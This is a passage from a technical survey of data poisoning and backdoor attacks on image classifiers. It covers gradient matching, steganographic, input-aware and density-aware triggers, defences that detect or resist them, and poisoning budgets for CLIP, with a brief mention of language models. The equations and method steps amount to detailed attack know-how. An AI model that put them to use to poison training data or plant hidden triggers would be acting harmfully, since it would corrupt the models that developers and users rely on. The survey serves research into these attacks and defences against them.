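MetaPoison took about six hours on a graphics processor to produce 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10, and the time needed grows with the size of the training set. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one processor. Their attack, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

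It starts from the simplest dirty-label attack. If the target were in the training set with the attacker's label, training would follow the gradient

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_t),y_p).$$

A clean-label attacker cannot add that example. But an example affects the weights only through its gradient, so other images will do if their gradients point the same way. Let $p_1,\dots,p_k$ be the poisoned images, which really do belong to the class $y_p$, and let $g_j=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(p_j),y_p)$ be the gradient of the loss on $p_j$. The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, keeps its weights fixed, and changes the pixels within a set limit to minimise

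$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot\sum_j g_j}{\|g_t\|\;\big\|\sum_j g_j\big\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the summed gradient of the poisoned images. The whole expression is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

A short calculation shows why the direction is enough. Let $g$ be the gradient of the developer's whole training loss, let $\gamma$ be the angle between $g$ and $g_t$, and let $M$ be a limit on how fast $g_t$ can change as the weights move. One training step of size $\alpha$ changes the target's loss $\ell_t$, measured with the attacker's label, from $\ell_t(\theta)$ to at most

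$$\ell_t(\theta)-\alpha\,\|g\|\,\|g_t\|\cos\gamma+\tfrac{M}{2}\,\alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

If the cosine is positive and the step is small enough, the second term outweighs the third and the loss falls. Each of the developer's training steps then makes the network more likely to give the target the attacker's label, even though the target is not in the training set. The cosine can be small because these reductions in loss add up over many steps. A network with random weights gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, which is a loss of 2.3. Training on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes takes about 15,600 steps, so an average fall of only 0.0001 per step would raise the probability of the attacker's label to almost a half.

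Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays above some positive number from a certain point in training onwards, and the steps are small enough, the weights approach a point where the gradient of the target's loss is zero. This does not guarantee success, because the gradient can also be zero where the loss is high. They say their strongest assumption is that the alignment lasts. The attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of weights, while the developer's network passes through thousands of others. The proof also concerns the gradient of all the training data, but the attacker controls only the poisoned data's contribution to that gradient.

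They therefore measured the alignment during training. For a poisoned network, the cosine between the target's gradient and the average training gradient, clean images included, stayed positive throughout. For a clean network it started positive and then turned negative, as expected, because ordinary training makes the network less likely to give the target the wrong label.

Gradient matching uses the gradients for the weights of every layer, so it avoids the weakness that defeated the single colliding image. In the final layer, though, the two attacks are nearly the same, because the gradient there is a multiple of an image's features. Matching gradients in that layer alone requires a weighted sum of the poisoned images' features to point in the same direction as the target's features, which is almost the same condition that Bullseye Polytope uses.

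The attack is also closely related to MetaPoison. If the attacker looks one step ahead instead of two, the target's loss changes by roughly $-\alpha\,g\cdot g_t$, so lowering that loss requires aligning the gradients. Surprisingly, gradient matching needs only one network, while MetaPoison failed with one. This may be partly because gradient matching ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues matched length as well as direction, success fell from 91% to 61%. The number of search steps also matters, since success was only 40% with 50 steps instead of 250.

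### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues chose ten random pairs of a target image and the label the attacker wanted it to get, and trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset. Each network was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer version of a widely used design. With 500 poisoned images and pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack always succeeded when the developer used no data augmentation (random shifts and mirroring). Augmentation cut the success rate to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91% when the attacker also applied it while searching for the pixel changes. Accuracy on other images changed by about 0.1 percentage points.

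To compare attacks, they kept their own procedure and changed only the objective, using first that of feature collision and then that of Bullseye Polytope. They ran MetaPoison with its original code. All the networks were trained from scratch with 500 poisoned images in the training set.

| Attack | Small six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
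| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

The pixel limit was 32 for the small network (except for MetaPoison) and 16 for ResNet-18. MetaPoison's settings were meant for a limit of 8 combined with a slight colour change, so this comparison may understate its effectiveness.

Adding targets quickly weakens the attack. With 500 poisoned images in total, the success rate was 90% for one target, 65% for each of two and 36% for each of four. Even with 2,000 poisoned images, the rate was only 18% for each of 16 targets. The targets were random and had little in common, so the poisoned images had to match a different gradient for each one.

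On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with a poisoning fraction of 0.05% and pixel changes of up to 8. Geiping and colleagues trained only one network per target in these experiments, usually for ten targets, so 80% probably means eight successes out of ten. The poisoning fraction makes the attack look smaller than it is, because all the poisoned images came from one class. Out of 1.28 million training images, 0.05% is about 640, or about half of a class of roughly 1,300. Many of the other ImageNet experiments used 0.1%, which is nearly the whole class. Huang and colleagues had already noted that 0.1% is the most an attacker can poison in a single class if there are 1,000 classes of equal size.

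An attacker who posts images online can't be sure the developer will collect them all. Geiping and colleagues simulated this by randomly removing clean and poisoned images before training. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed, and in three of five with 70% removed. They also trained models with Cloud AutoML on a poisoned ImageNet, allowing pixel changes of up to 32. In five training runs with the same target, an otter, the attacker's label was the top prediction once and among the top five every time.

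### The same test for every attack

By 2020, the published success rates came from different networks, pixel limits, training methods and pairs of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark to make them comparable. It picks the target and base images at random and uses the same picks for every attack. No pixel may change by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker can poison 500 images and can use a trained ResNet-18 to design them. The developer trains a ResNet-18 or a network of a different design, MobileNetV2 or VGG11, for 200 passes with data augmentation. Each result comes from 100 runs.

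| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | 45% | 25% | 8% |

Only gradient matching worked more than occasionally, and its success rate was half of what Geiping and colleagues had measured on ResNet-18 with a pixel limit of 16. The rate fell to 8% if the developer chose VGG11. Geiping and colleagues got similar results on the same benchmark, and raised the rate for VGG11 to 35% by using two networks of each of three designs to create the poisoned images. This only partly solves the problem, because their attacker still had to include the developer's design among the three.

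Success rates fall just as steeply when only the final layer is trained and the developer's network differs in design from the attacker's. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, as well as on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every run when the attacker had the developer's frozen network, and in 10.5% of runs when the developer used another design. For feature collision, the rates were 49% and 2%.

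They also recreated the original experiments and changed one condition at a time. Their version of the attack with 50 blended images on a pretrained AlexNet worked better than Shafahi and colleagues had reported, but hardly any of that success remained after the changes.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As in the original experiment | 92% |
| Usual training method, with data augmentation | 51% |
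| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet, for both attacker and developer | 4% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% |
| Images designed on AlexNet, developer uses ResNet-18 | 4% |

The earlier rates were correct for the test conditions, but those conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. A developer in 2020 was unlikely to use a small AlexNet or to train without augmentation. The pixel limit matters as much as the network, because without it the attacker could make changes that a person would notice.

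The number of poisoned images may also be higher than a real attacker could manage. On CIFAR-10, 500 images are 10% of the class they come from. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same website. The most common source supplied between 5 images, for frogs, and 14, for dogs. Someone who controlled that website could reach 10% of a class for some searches, but an ordinary contributor could not.

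Bullseye Polytope clearly did far better on TinyImageNet than the 1% to 3% it managed on CIFAR-10. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a 16-layer network from scratch on TinyImageNet with 250 poisoned images (0.25%), it succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%, though with only 25 runs each, the difference between the two attacks could be chance. Xu and colleagues later found something similar with 50 poisoned images (0.05%). Averaged over their six groups of attacks on one TinyImageNet class, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 62% of the time and gradient matching 67%. Geiping and colleagues had found that attacks on features work from scratch only in shallow networks, but a 16-layer network is not much shallower than ResNet-18. The data may explain the result, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class and networks classify it much less accurately than CIFAR-10.

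### Tests and attacks since 2024

Gradient matching is still a standard attack for testing defences. Han and colleagues chose it in 2026 as one of three representative clean-label attacks, together with feature collision and Bullseye Polytope. Xu and colleagues repeated gradient matching on a much larger scale than before. They took 100 photographs of airplanes from CIFAR-10, used each of the other nine classes as the attacker's label, and trained eight ResNet-18 networks for every combination of photograph and label. With 500 poisoned images, the average success rate was 79%, but it varied widely between photographs. To measure the strongest threat, they assumed that the attacker knew the developer's network design, training method and clean data.

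These attacks still aim at one exact picture, which limits their use against physical objects. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) extends gradient matching to several known views of an object, to change the predicted label of new views as well. It matches both the direction of the gradients and the distance between them. For a single image, Geiping and colleagues had found that matching direction alone was more effective, except in very narrow networks.

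Researchers can now optimise the poisoning objective directly, which Huang and colleagues had considered intractable for deep networks. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) does this with metagradients, which measure how a change in the training data affects the finished model. Calculating them requires modifying the training procedure so that small changes to the data have smooth effects on the result. The attack altered both images and labels to reduce overall accuracy. Poisoning 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images (2.5%) reduced test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it by less than one percentage point. The same calculation could in principle minimise the loss on a single target. However, the network in this test trained for only 12 passes through a small dataset, and the attack would need far more computation for a model the size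 of those that companies train on web data.

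## Triggers that differ from image to image

Networks learn backdoors almost perfectly even when each poisoned image carries a different pattern. This is surprising because a shared trigger works on new images when every poisoned image strengthens the network's response to it. Different patterns seem to give the images nothing to reinforce, so the network might be expected to store thousands of separate wrong answers or learn nothing useful to the attacker. The best-known attack of this kind hides a message in each image.

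### Hiding a message in an image

Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as writing in invisible ink in a private letter, so that nobody suspects the message is there. Digital images are well suited to it because they hold more detail than people can see. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, using eight binary digits, or bits, for each number. Replacing the last bit changes the number by at most 1, for example from 142 (10001110) to 143 (10001111). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 last bits, enough to store 384 characters of plain text.

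Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, used this method to plant a backdoor. They wrote the same text, such as "Apple" repeated many times, into images from one class, gave those images the attacker's label, and retrained a network on them together with the clean data. A longer text changes more of the image but is easier for the network to learn. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images (2,500) poisoned, the network needed 300 passes through the data to learn a text of 200 characters, but only 11 for 600 characters, which take up some of the second-to-last bits as well as the last.

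This trigger is invisible, but all the poisoned images share it: their last bits form the same pattern in the same place. The attacker changes different pixels in different images because some of the bits already have the right value.

Newer methods train a neural network to place the message in the image. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) trained two networks together, an encoder that hides a code in a photograph and a decoder that recovers it. They also trained the pair to handle the distortions from printing a picture and photographing the print. The decoder could read 56-bit codes from videos of the pictures, despite changes in lighting and viewing angle.

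### Noise that carries a string

Li and colleagues used the same design for the attack that other papers call ISSBA or SSBA. The encoder $E$ takes an image $x$ and a short string $s$ and returns an image that looks much the same. The decoder $D$ tries to read the string from that image. The attacker trains both on clean images to minimise

$$\lambda_1\|E(x,s)-x\|^2+\lambda_2\,P(E(x,s),x)+\lambda_3\,C(E(x,s))+\lambda_4\,\ell\big(D(E(x,s)),s\big),$$

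where the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The first three terms keep the encoded image close to the original. The first compares the pixels, $P$ estimates how different the two images look to a person, and $C$ is the score of a third network that penalises visible distortion. The last term is the decoder's error in reading the string. To keep all four terms small, the encoder fits the noise to the image, so the same string produces different noise in different pictures.

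After this training the attacker no longer needs the decoder. The attacker picks one string, which can be the name of the attacker's label or a random character. They use the encoder to hide the string in some of the training images and give those images the attacker's label. The developer then trains a network on the data in the usual way. To use the backdoor, the attacker encodes the same string into any image. The attacker doesn't need to know the developer's network and has no influence on its training beyond the poisoned images.

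Written as a formula, with $\tau(x)$ for the trigger on image $x$, the definition that Li and colleagues give of a sample-specific attack is

$$\tau(x_i)\neq\tau(x_j)\quad\text{for all } x_i\neq x_j.$$

This is easy to satisfy, since two triggers that differ in a single pixel count as different.

### Results on objects and faces

Li and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes for objects, with 500 training images and 50 test images in each. For faces, they used the 100 people with the most pictures in MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, for a total of 30,400 training images and 7,600 test images. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set with 10% of the training images poisoned, or 10,000 photographs of objects and 3,040 faces. For comparison, they ran two attacks that put the same trigger on every image they poison, a small white square with a cross in one corner. BadNets pastes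 the square on at full strength, and the blended attack makes it faint.

| Attack | Success, objects | Clean accuracy, objects | Success, faces | Clean accuracy, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 85.8% | 0.1% | 97.3% |
| Shared square (BadNets) | 99.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Faint shared square (blended) | 95.8% | 85.1% | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Per-input noise | 99.5% | 85.5% | 100% | 96.5% |

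The per-input noise worked about as well as the plain square and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. With VGG-16, a network of a different design, the noise succeeded on 98.6% of object images and all face images.

The noise is stronger than one would expect from the word "invisible". On ImageNet, the largest change to a colour value was about 83 on the scale of 0 to 255, and the signal-to-noise ratio that Li and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 11. Many of the attacks on single target inputs limited changes to at most 8 or 16. The blended square is fainter by the same measures, but it covers less than 1% of the image, and Li and colleagues found it quite obvious on dark backgrounds. They judge their own poisoned images to be still natural-looking.

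Someone inspecting the training data would notice the wrong labels sooner than the noise, because every poisoned image has the attacker's chosen label, whatever it shows. In the ImageNet experiment, the attacker's chosen class had 500 correctly labelled images and received about 10,000 poisoned ones, or about twenty mislabelled images for each correct one. Even at a poisoning fraction of 2%, where the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, mislabelled images would outnumber correct ones by about four to one.

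In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 neural networks from 38,387 apps and planted steganographic backdoors in those whose function they could work out. Their attack succeeded 12.5% more often on average than an earlier one that adds extra modules to the network. However, the attacker retrains the network and puts the altered copy back into the app, which requires much more access than adding images to someone else's training set.

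### A rule or ten thousand stored answers

Memorising the poisoned images can't explain these results, because every test image and the noise on it were new to the network. If the developer had removed one of the 10,000 poisoned photographs before training, the network would still give it the attacker's label about 99.5% of the time, as it does for other unseen images with a trigger. By Feldman's measure, the average memorisation value of a poisoned photograph is therefore at most about 0.005.

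It is harder to say what rule the network has learned. When Li and colleagues swapped the noise between ImageNet pictures, the success rate was only 23.3%, so most of the effect depends on the match between the noise and the picture under it. If the network responded only to a component shared by all the noise patterns, too faint for a person to see, the swap shouldn't have mattered. But the patterns must have something in common, because the success rate for a clean network was zero.

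Swapped noise worked 98.1% of the time on faces, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues had aligned and cropped all the pictures. An encoder that fits its noise to the picture would then have produced similar noise for each face, so the face network may have learned something close to a shared trigger.

The rule hardly depends on what the picture shows, as long as the encoder has processed it. The ImageNet network gave the attacker's label to every encoded photograph from another collection, COCO, and to every encoded image of random noise. The face network, trained only on faces, gave it to 99.9% of each set. The COCO result is stronger evidence than the noise result, because a network has to give random noise some label and may give nearly all such images the same one. The noise result would be more informative if compared with the rate for noise images without a trigger.

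The encoder doesn't have to be trained on the same kind of data as the victim network either. An encoder trained on ImageNet produced a 99.5% success rate on the face network, and an encoder trained on faces produced 99.4% on the ImageNet network.

These tests suggest that the network has learned, roughly as the decoder has, to recognise the encoder's noise in any picture, although the pixels differ each time. The earlier calculation for a shared trigger shows how this can happen, because it depends only on the features of the poisoned images, not their pixels. If the earlier layers learn to map thousands of different noise patterns to roughly the same direction in feature space, the final layer can treat them all as one trigger.

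The network may be detecting traces left by the encoder rather than the specific string. Every poisoned image contained the same string, so the tests above can't distinguish these two explanations. Encoding a different string into the test images would show which is right. If the network also gave those images the attacker's label, it would be detecting the encoder's traces regardless of the string.

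A recent attack gives further reason to think that features matter more than pixels. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, point out that the networks in earlier work had already seen varied triggers during training, so success on new images doesn't show that a backdoor extends to new kinds of trigger. In their attack, the victim's training data contain only one trigger, and the attacker later uses a family of new ones. They report high success rates for the whole family, only slightly different from the rate for the original trigger. According to their analysis, a new trigger must work if the features it produces are close enough to those produced by the original trigger. How close they must be depends on how far the original trigger's features lie from the decision boundary. This result relies on several assumptions, including that the attacker's own network is a fair guide to the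 victim's.

### Triggers that fail on other images

The steganographic attack makes triggers different but does nothing to stop them from being interchangeable. In the stricter attack by Nguyen and Tran, a generator $g$ looks at an image and produces a pattern that replaces a small part of it. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, and shows the classifier three kinds of image:

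- In 10% of cases, the image carries its own trigger and the attacker's label.
- In another 10%, the image carries a trigger made for a different image and keeps its correct label.
- In the remaining 80%, the image is clean.

Training on images with mismatched triggers pushes the classifier to respond only when the trigger matches the image. If it responded to something that all the triggers share, it would misclassify the mismatched images and the loss would rise. The steganographic attack doesn't use such images in training, which may be why its triggers were interchangeable on faces.

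The generator needs pressure as well. For two images $x$ and $x'$, Nguyen and Tran add the term

$$\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}$$

to the loss. It is large when the generator gives similar triggers to different images. Without it, the generator settles on one trigger for everything, which suggests that a shared trigger is the easier solution and that training will find it unless something rules it out.

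Even with the counterexamples, a trigger made for one image has some effect on others. A mismatched trigger lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.3% to 96.8% on traffic signs.

As published, this attack requires control of the training process. But Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, turned it into ordinary data poisoning. They ran the original attack to obtain the generator, used it to prepare poisoned images, and trained a new network on those images in the normal way. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (2,500 images), the attack success rate was 100%. The joint training in the original attack was meant to make each image's trigger fail on other images, and this rate doesn't show whether the triggers still failed that way in the new network.

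### Triggers where clean data are sparse

Most of these attacks choose the trigger by how it looks or how well it works. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, a density-aware attack, instead choose it by where the triggered images end up among the clean ones. Suppose the developer's network is the best possible classifier for the data it receives. Let $q$ be the poisoning fraction, $d(x)$ the density of clean images around $x$, $d_T(x)$ the density of triggered images there, and $\pi(x)$ the probability that a clean network would give $x$ the attacker's label. The poisoned network then gives $x$ that label with probability

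$$\frac{(1-q)\,d(x)\,\pi(x)+q\,d_T(x)}{(1-q)\,d(x)+q\,d_T(x)}.$$

For example, suppose the poisoning fraction is 1% and a clean network would never call a certain triggered frog a ship. If triggered and clean images are equally dense around that frog, the probability of "ship" is 1%. It rises to 50% if triggered images are 99 times as dense there, and to 91% if they are 1,000 times as dense. The attacker therefore does best by putting triggered images where there are hardly any clean ones, which also leaves the network's answers on clean images unchanged. Wang, Xian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for shared triggers, which work best in the direction where clean data vary least.

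The attack alternates between estimating the ratio of the two densities and adjusting a generator that computes a different faint pattern for each image. No pixel changes by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The success rate without a defence was between 97.8% and 100% on four datasets, at poisoning fractions from 0.5% to 5%.

The density-aware attack is more notable for how well its backdoor survives repair. One common repair is to retrain the finished network on a small set of clean images. Wang, Li and Wong argue that this can't correct the network's behaviour in regions with no clean images. They tested feature shift tuning, a strong version of the repair, with a clean set 2% the size of the training data. It cut the steganographic attack's success rate to between 0% and 1.4%, but the density-aware attack still succeeded 31.5% to 100% of the time. They report that the density-aware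 attack beat the strongest competing attack by 50 to 85 percentage points, although their results table implies a wider range, from about 30 to nearly 100.

How well the backdoor survives also depends on the attacker's own classifier, which helps to shape the triggers. Wang, Li and Wong varied the size of this classifier on CIFAR-10, then retrained only the victim's earlier layers on clean images. Before this repair, the attack's success rate was above 99% with every classifier. Afterwards, it was 79% with the largest and 13% with the smallest. SampDetox, a defence that tries to clean each image before the network classifies it, worked better. It reduced the density-aware attack's success rate to 17%, compared with 1.5% for the steganographic attack.

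### Why searching for one pattern fails

Many early defences rely on the trigger being the same in every image. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the network give that label to any clean image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the network probably has a backdoor. Against BadNets, the search recovers something like the attacker's white square. Li and colleagues found that it returned meaningless patterns against the steganographic attack, because no small pattern would make the network give the attacker's label to any clean image.

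While the network is in use, STRIP tests an image by overlaying other pictures on it and checking whether the predicted label stays the same. A strong trigger shared across images would keep the label the same. When the trigger has to match its image, the overlay destroys the match, and the label varies as it would for a clean image.

Some defences compare the features of suspicious images with those of clean ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that these defences rely on assumptions that don't hold for per-input triggers. SCAn, for example, assumes that clean and triggered images have different average features and that the features are normally distributed. Ma and colleagues found that with per-input triggers, the averages were less useful for telling the two apart, and about 60% of features failed a normality test. SCAn also needs roughly 50 triggered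 images before it can reliably detect more, by which time an attacker could have got through a login system dozens of times.

The variety of the triggers probably explains only part of this. A defence called DF-TND looks for a label whose score rises unusually when one computed change is applied to images. It should have had a good chance of finding the attacker's label in the face network, where almost any trigger worked on any face, but it failed there too. Gao and colleagues also found that Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, failed against some shared triggers. After Fine-Pruning, an attack that blends a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image still succeeded 77% of the time on CIFAR-10. A trigger that is faint and spread over the whole image may be hard to find whether or not it is shared.

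### Defences that need no common pattern

Ma and colleagues designed their own detector, Beatrix, for triggers that vary. It looks at which parts of a network are active together. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the lists of activations of two parts of a layer, their entry in the Gram matrix is

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k a_{ik}\,a_{jk},$$

which is large when both are strongly active in the same places. Beatrix also computes versions in which it first raises the activations to a higher power, so that strong activations count for more. From a small set of clean images, it learns which values are normal for each class. A frog with a trigger may get the label "ship", but the network still arrives at that label through a combination of activations that real ships rarely produce. On per-input triggers, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1%, a measure that combines the share of triggered images it finds with the share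 of its alarms that are correct. The best earlier method reached 36.9%.

Newer attacks have evaded Beatrix. *DSBA* (2026) describes a backdoor with varying triggers in networks trained on unlabeled images. Beatrix had detected an earlier attack on such networks with more than 96.9% accuracy, but its accuracy against this one was below 50%, no better than guessing. The triggered images deviated from the normal values about as much as clean ones did.

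Other defences act during training, before the network has learned the backdoor. Adaptive splitting, by Gao and colleagues, divides the training set into a trusted pool and a suspect pool and keeps revising the division. The network learns from both images and labels in the trusted pool, but uses the suspect pool's images without their labels. It can therefore still learn what frogs look like from a poisoned frog image in the suspect pool, without learning from the false label to classify a frog with a trigger as a ship.

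The trusted pool starts with ten images per class that the developer knows to be clean. The method first adds the images whose labels the network already predicts best. This excludes poisoned images, whose labels the network has not learned, but also clean images that are difficult to classify. To separate the two, the method copies the network and trains the copy for one pass over the whole dataset, including the suspect labels. The loss on poisoned images drops sharply, because a backdoor is quick to learn, while the loss on difficult clean images barely changes. The method then adds the images with the smallest drop to the trusted pool and discards the copy.

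None of these steps requires the triggers to look alike. Gao and colleagues compared the method with four others on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images.

| Defence | Steganographic triggers | Input-aware triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 94.3% | 100% / 94.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 100% / 94.3% | 98.1% / 89.3% |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.7% / 89.6% | 4.2% / 82.8% |
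| Anti-backdoor learning | 1.2% / 89.2% | 5.1% / 93.4% |
| Decoupling | 0.5% / 83.2% | 100% / 91.6% |
| Adaptive splitting | 2.1% / 92.4% | 1.3% / 93.2% |

Three older methods also stopped the steganographic attack, though each reduced accuracy by at least four and a half points. Decoupling, which first learns features without any labels, failed completely against input-aware triggers. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a stage that trains the final layer on all the labels, including the poisoned ones. The first three defences in the table had an advantage because the researchers tuned their settings for each attack and reported the best result.

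Adaptive splitting depends on having few poisoned images among the 100 it starts with. In a separate test of four attacks, none of them steganographic or input-aware, it stopped all of them when up to three of the starting images were poisoned. When four were poisoned, two of the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time. Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence, using a trigger meant to make a network learn poisoned and clean images equally quickly. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 1.4%, probably because the attacker had optimised the trigger on a different network.

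A company that uses someone else's network can't change how it was trained. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, propose TRIM, a defence for this case that needs only the network's outputs. TRIM divides an incoming image into regions, paints over one region at a time with plausible content, and checks whether the label changes. It then paints over all the regions that changed the label and classifies the cleaned image. In tests that included input-aware triggers, it cut attack success rates to as low as 1.16%. TRIM skips large regions because they probably show the main object or the background. This suits a trigger that covers a small part of the image, but noise spread over the whole image would remain in the regions it skips.

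The density-aware attack would be a harder test for adaptive splitting than the attacks in the table. Its triggers resist repair because clean images can't correct a trained network in regions that contain no clean images. Adaptive splitting, however, tries to keep the network from learning the wrong labels during training. It might even catch triggered images more easily when they lie far from all clean ones, if the network learns their labels especially fast.

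## How many poisoned examples each attack needs

A backdoor usually takes more poisoned examples than an attack on one input. In the tests by Carlini and Terzis described earlier, three poisoned examples out of 3 million (0.0001%) gave a 40% success rate on a single image, while a backdoor needed about 300 (0.01%) for a 50% success rate. This is the closest comparison because both attacks used the same type of network, CLIP, and the same captioned images. Carlini and Terzis picked the target images at random, picked the attacker's labels at random from 1,000 classes, and measured the success rates over 32 trained networks.

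CLIP should be harder to poison than an ordinary classifier. When a classifier trains on a mislabelled picture, it can lower the loss only by changing its output for that picture. CLIP can instead change the features it computes from the caption, which doesn't help an attacker who wants the picture misclassified. The attacker can make this less likely by pairing the picture with many different captions.

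Part of the hundredfold gap may come from those captions. Carlini and Terzis took the backdoor captions only from the training data, but for targeted poisoning they also let the attacker use 80 standard phrases, such as "a photo of a basketball", which CLIP compares with an image to classify it. Training CLIP on the target image paired with the same phrases it uses at test time probably makes the attack easier.

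They repeated the targeted attack on YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and 15 poisoned examples worked 20% of the time. Three poisoned examples in 3 million, the same fraction, had worked twice as often. If both rates come from 32 networks, the difference could be due to chance.

### Number or fraction

Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied the amount of clean data. Measuring backdoor success rates directly had taken them nearly 10,000 hours of processor time, so they switched to a measure that varies less from run to run, the cosine similarity between the network's features for two pictures with the patch. The more similar the features of two pictures, the more likely the network is to put them in the same class. Two unrelated pictures usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In a network with a backdoor from 300 poisoned examples,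 two pictures with the patch averaged 0.78, about five standard deviations higher.

By this measure, 300 poisoned examples worked equally well among 50,000 training examples (0.6%) and among 3 million (0.01%). With 75 poisoned examples, the attack was just as strong with up to a million training examples, but weaker with two and three million.

This suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than the fraction, but the results also fit an explanation in which attacks weaken below a certain fraction. The attack with 75 examples still worked at 0.0075% and had weakened at 0.00375%. Carlini and Terzis did not test the attack with 300 examples below 0.01%. They would have needed 4 to 8 million training examples to test it in the range where the smaller attack weakened. The experiments by Souly and colleagues on language models are better evidence for a fixed number, because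 250 poisoned documents worked at fractions that differed about twentyfold.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs matters most for very large datasets. Carlini and Terzis estimate that if an attacker had to poison the same fraction of the data as in typical earlier clean-label attacks, they would have to alter a million images in the dataset used to train the original CLIP.

Patch size and network size also affected how well the backdoor worked. With 75 poisoned examples, a patch of 2 by 2 pixels failed, one of 4 by 4 began to work, and one of 16 by 16 worked better. Patches larger than that were not clearly better. A network with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs and hardly at all in others, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

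### How suddenly a backdoor appears

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, tested whether attackers gain by choosing which images to poison instead of picking them at random. They measured several attacks at very low poisoning fractions. The table gives the success rates for random selection on CIFAR-10, each averaged over three runs with a 34-layer network.

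| Trigger | 27 images (0.054%) | 54 (0.108%) | 108 (0.216%) | 216 (0.432%) | 432 (0.864%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.9% | 1.7% | 62.6% | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| Picture blended in (blended attack) | 8.9% | 23.7% | 50.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| Optimised watermark (Trojan-WM) | 3.4% | 23.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Steganographic noise (SSBA) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 60.4% |
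| Ramp pattern, clean labels (SIG) | 3.5% | 6.2% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 36.5% |

The patch has a sharp threshold. With 54 poisoned images it appears not to work, but with 108 it works on most images. The blended picture starts to work with fewer poisoned images and improves more gradually, so it is more effective than the patch at 54 images but less effective at 108. The watermark is the most effective from 108 images onwards, probably because the attacker designs it to activate particular neurons strongly.

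The earlier calculation for a shared trigger may explain the threshold. The trigger's effect on an image's score grows smoothly with the number of poisoned images, but the label changes only when the score crosses the decision boundary. If many test images start at similar distances from the boundary, their labels change at about the same number of poisoned images.

The threshold is higher when the attacker wants the network to learn a more complicated rule. In one version of the patch attack, the target label for each triggered image is the class after its true class in the list, instead of one fixed label, so the network must use both the patch and the object in the picture. This version succeeded 0.9% of the time with 108 poisoned images, 39.9% with 216 and 75.5% with 432.

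Results near a threshold vary widely between runs. The standard deviation is 14 percentage points for the 39.9% result and 12 points for the watermark's 23.3%. Three runs show roughly where an attack begins to work, but they are too few to give an exact number.

### Whether per-input triggers need more

The steganographic attack by Li and colleagues still worked more than 95% of the time with 2% of the training images poisoned (2,000 photographs of objects or 608 faces). A smaller fraction might also have worked.

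In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) planted many different backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks to test a defence. They poisoned 0.3% of the training images (at most 150) for the patch and blended attacks, but 2% (at most 1,000) for the steganographic attack, so that it would succeed reliably. The steganographic attack then succeeded 99.9% of the time, which suggests that they poisoned more images than they needed to.

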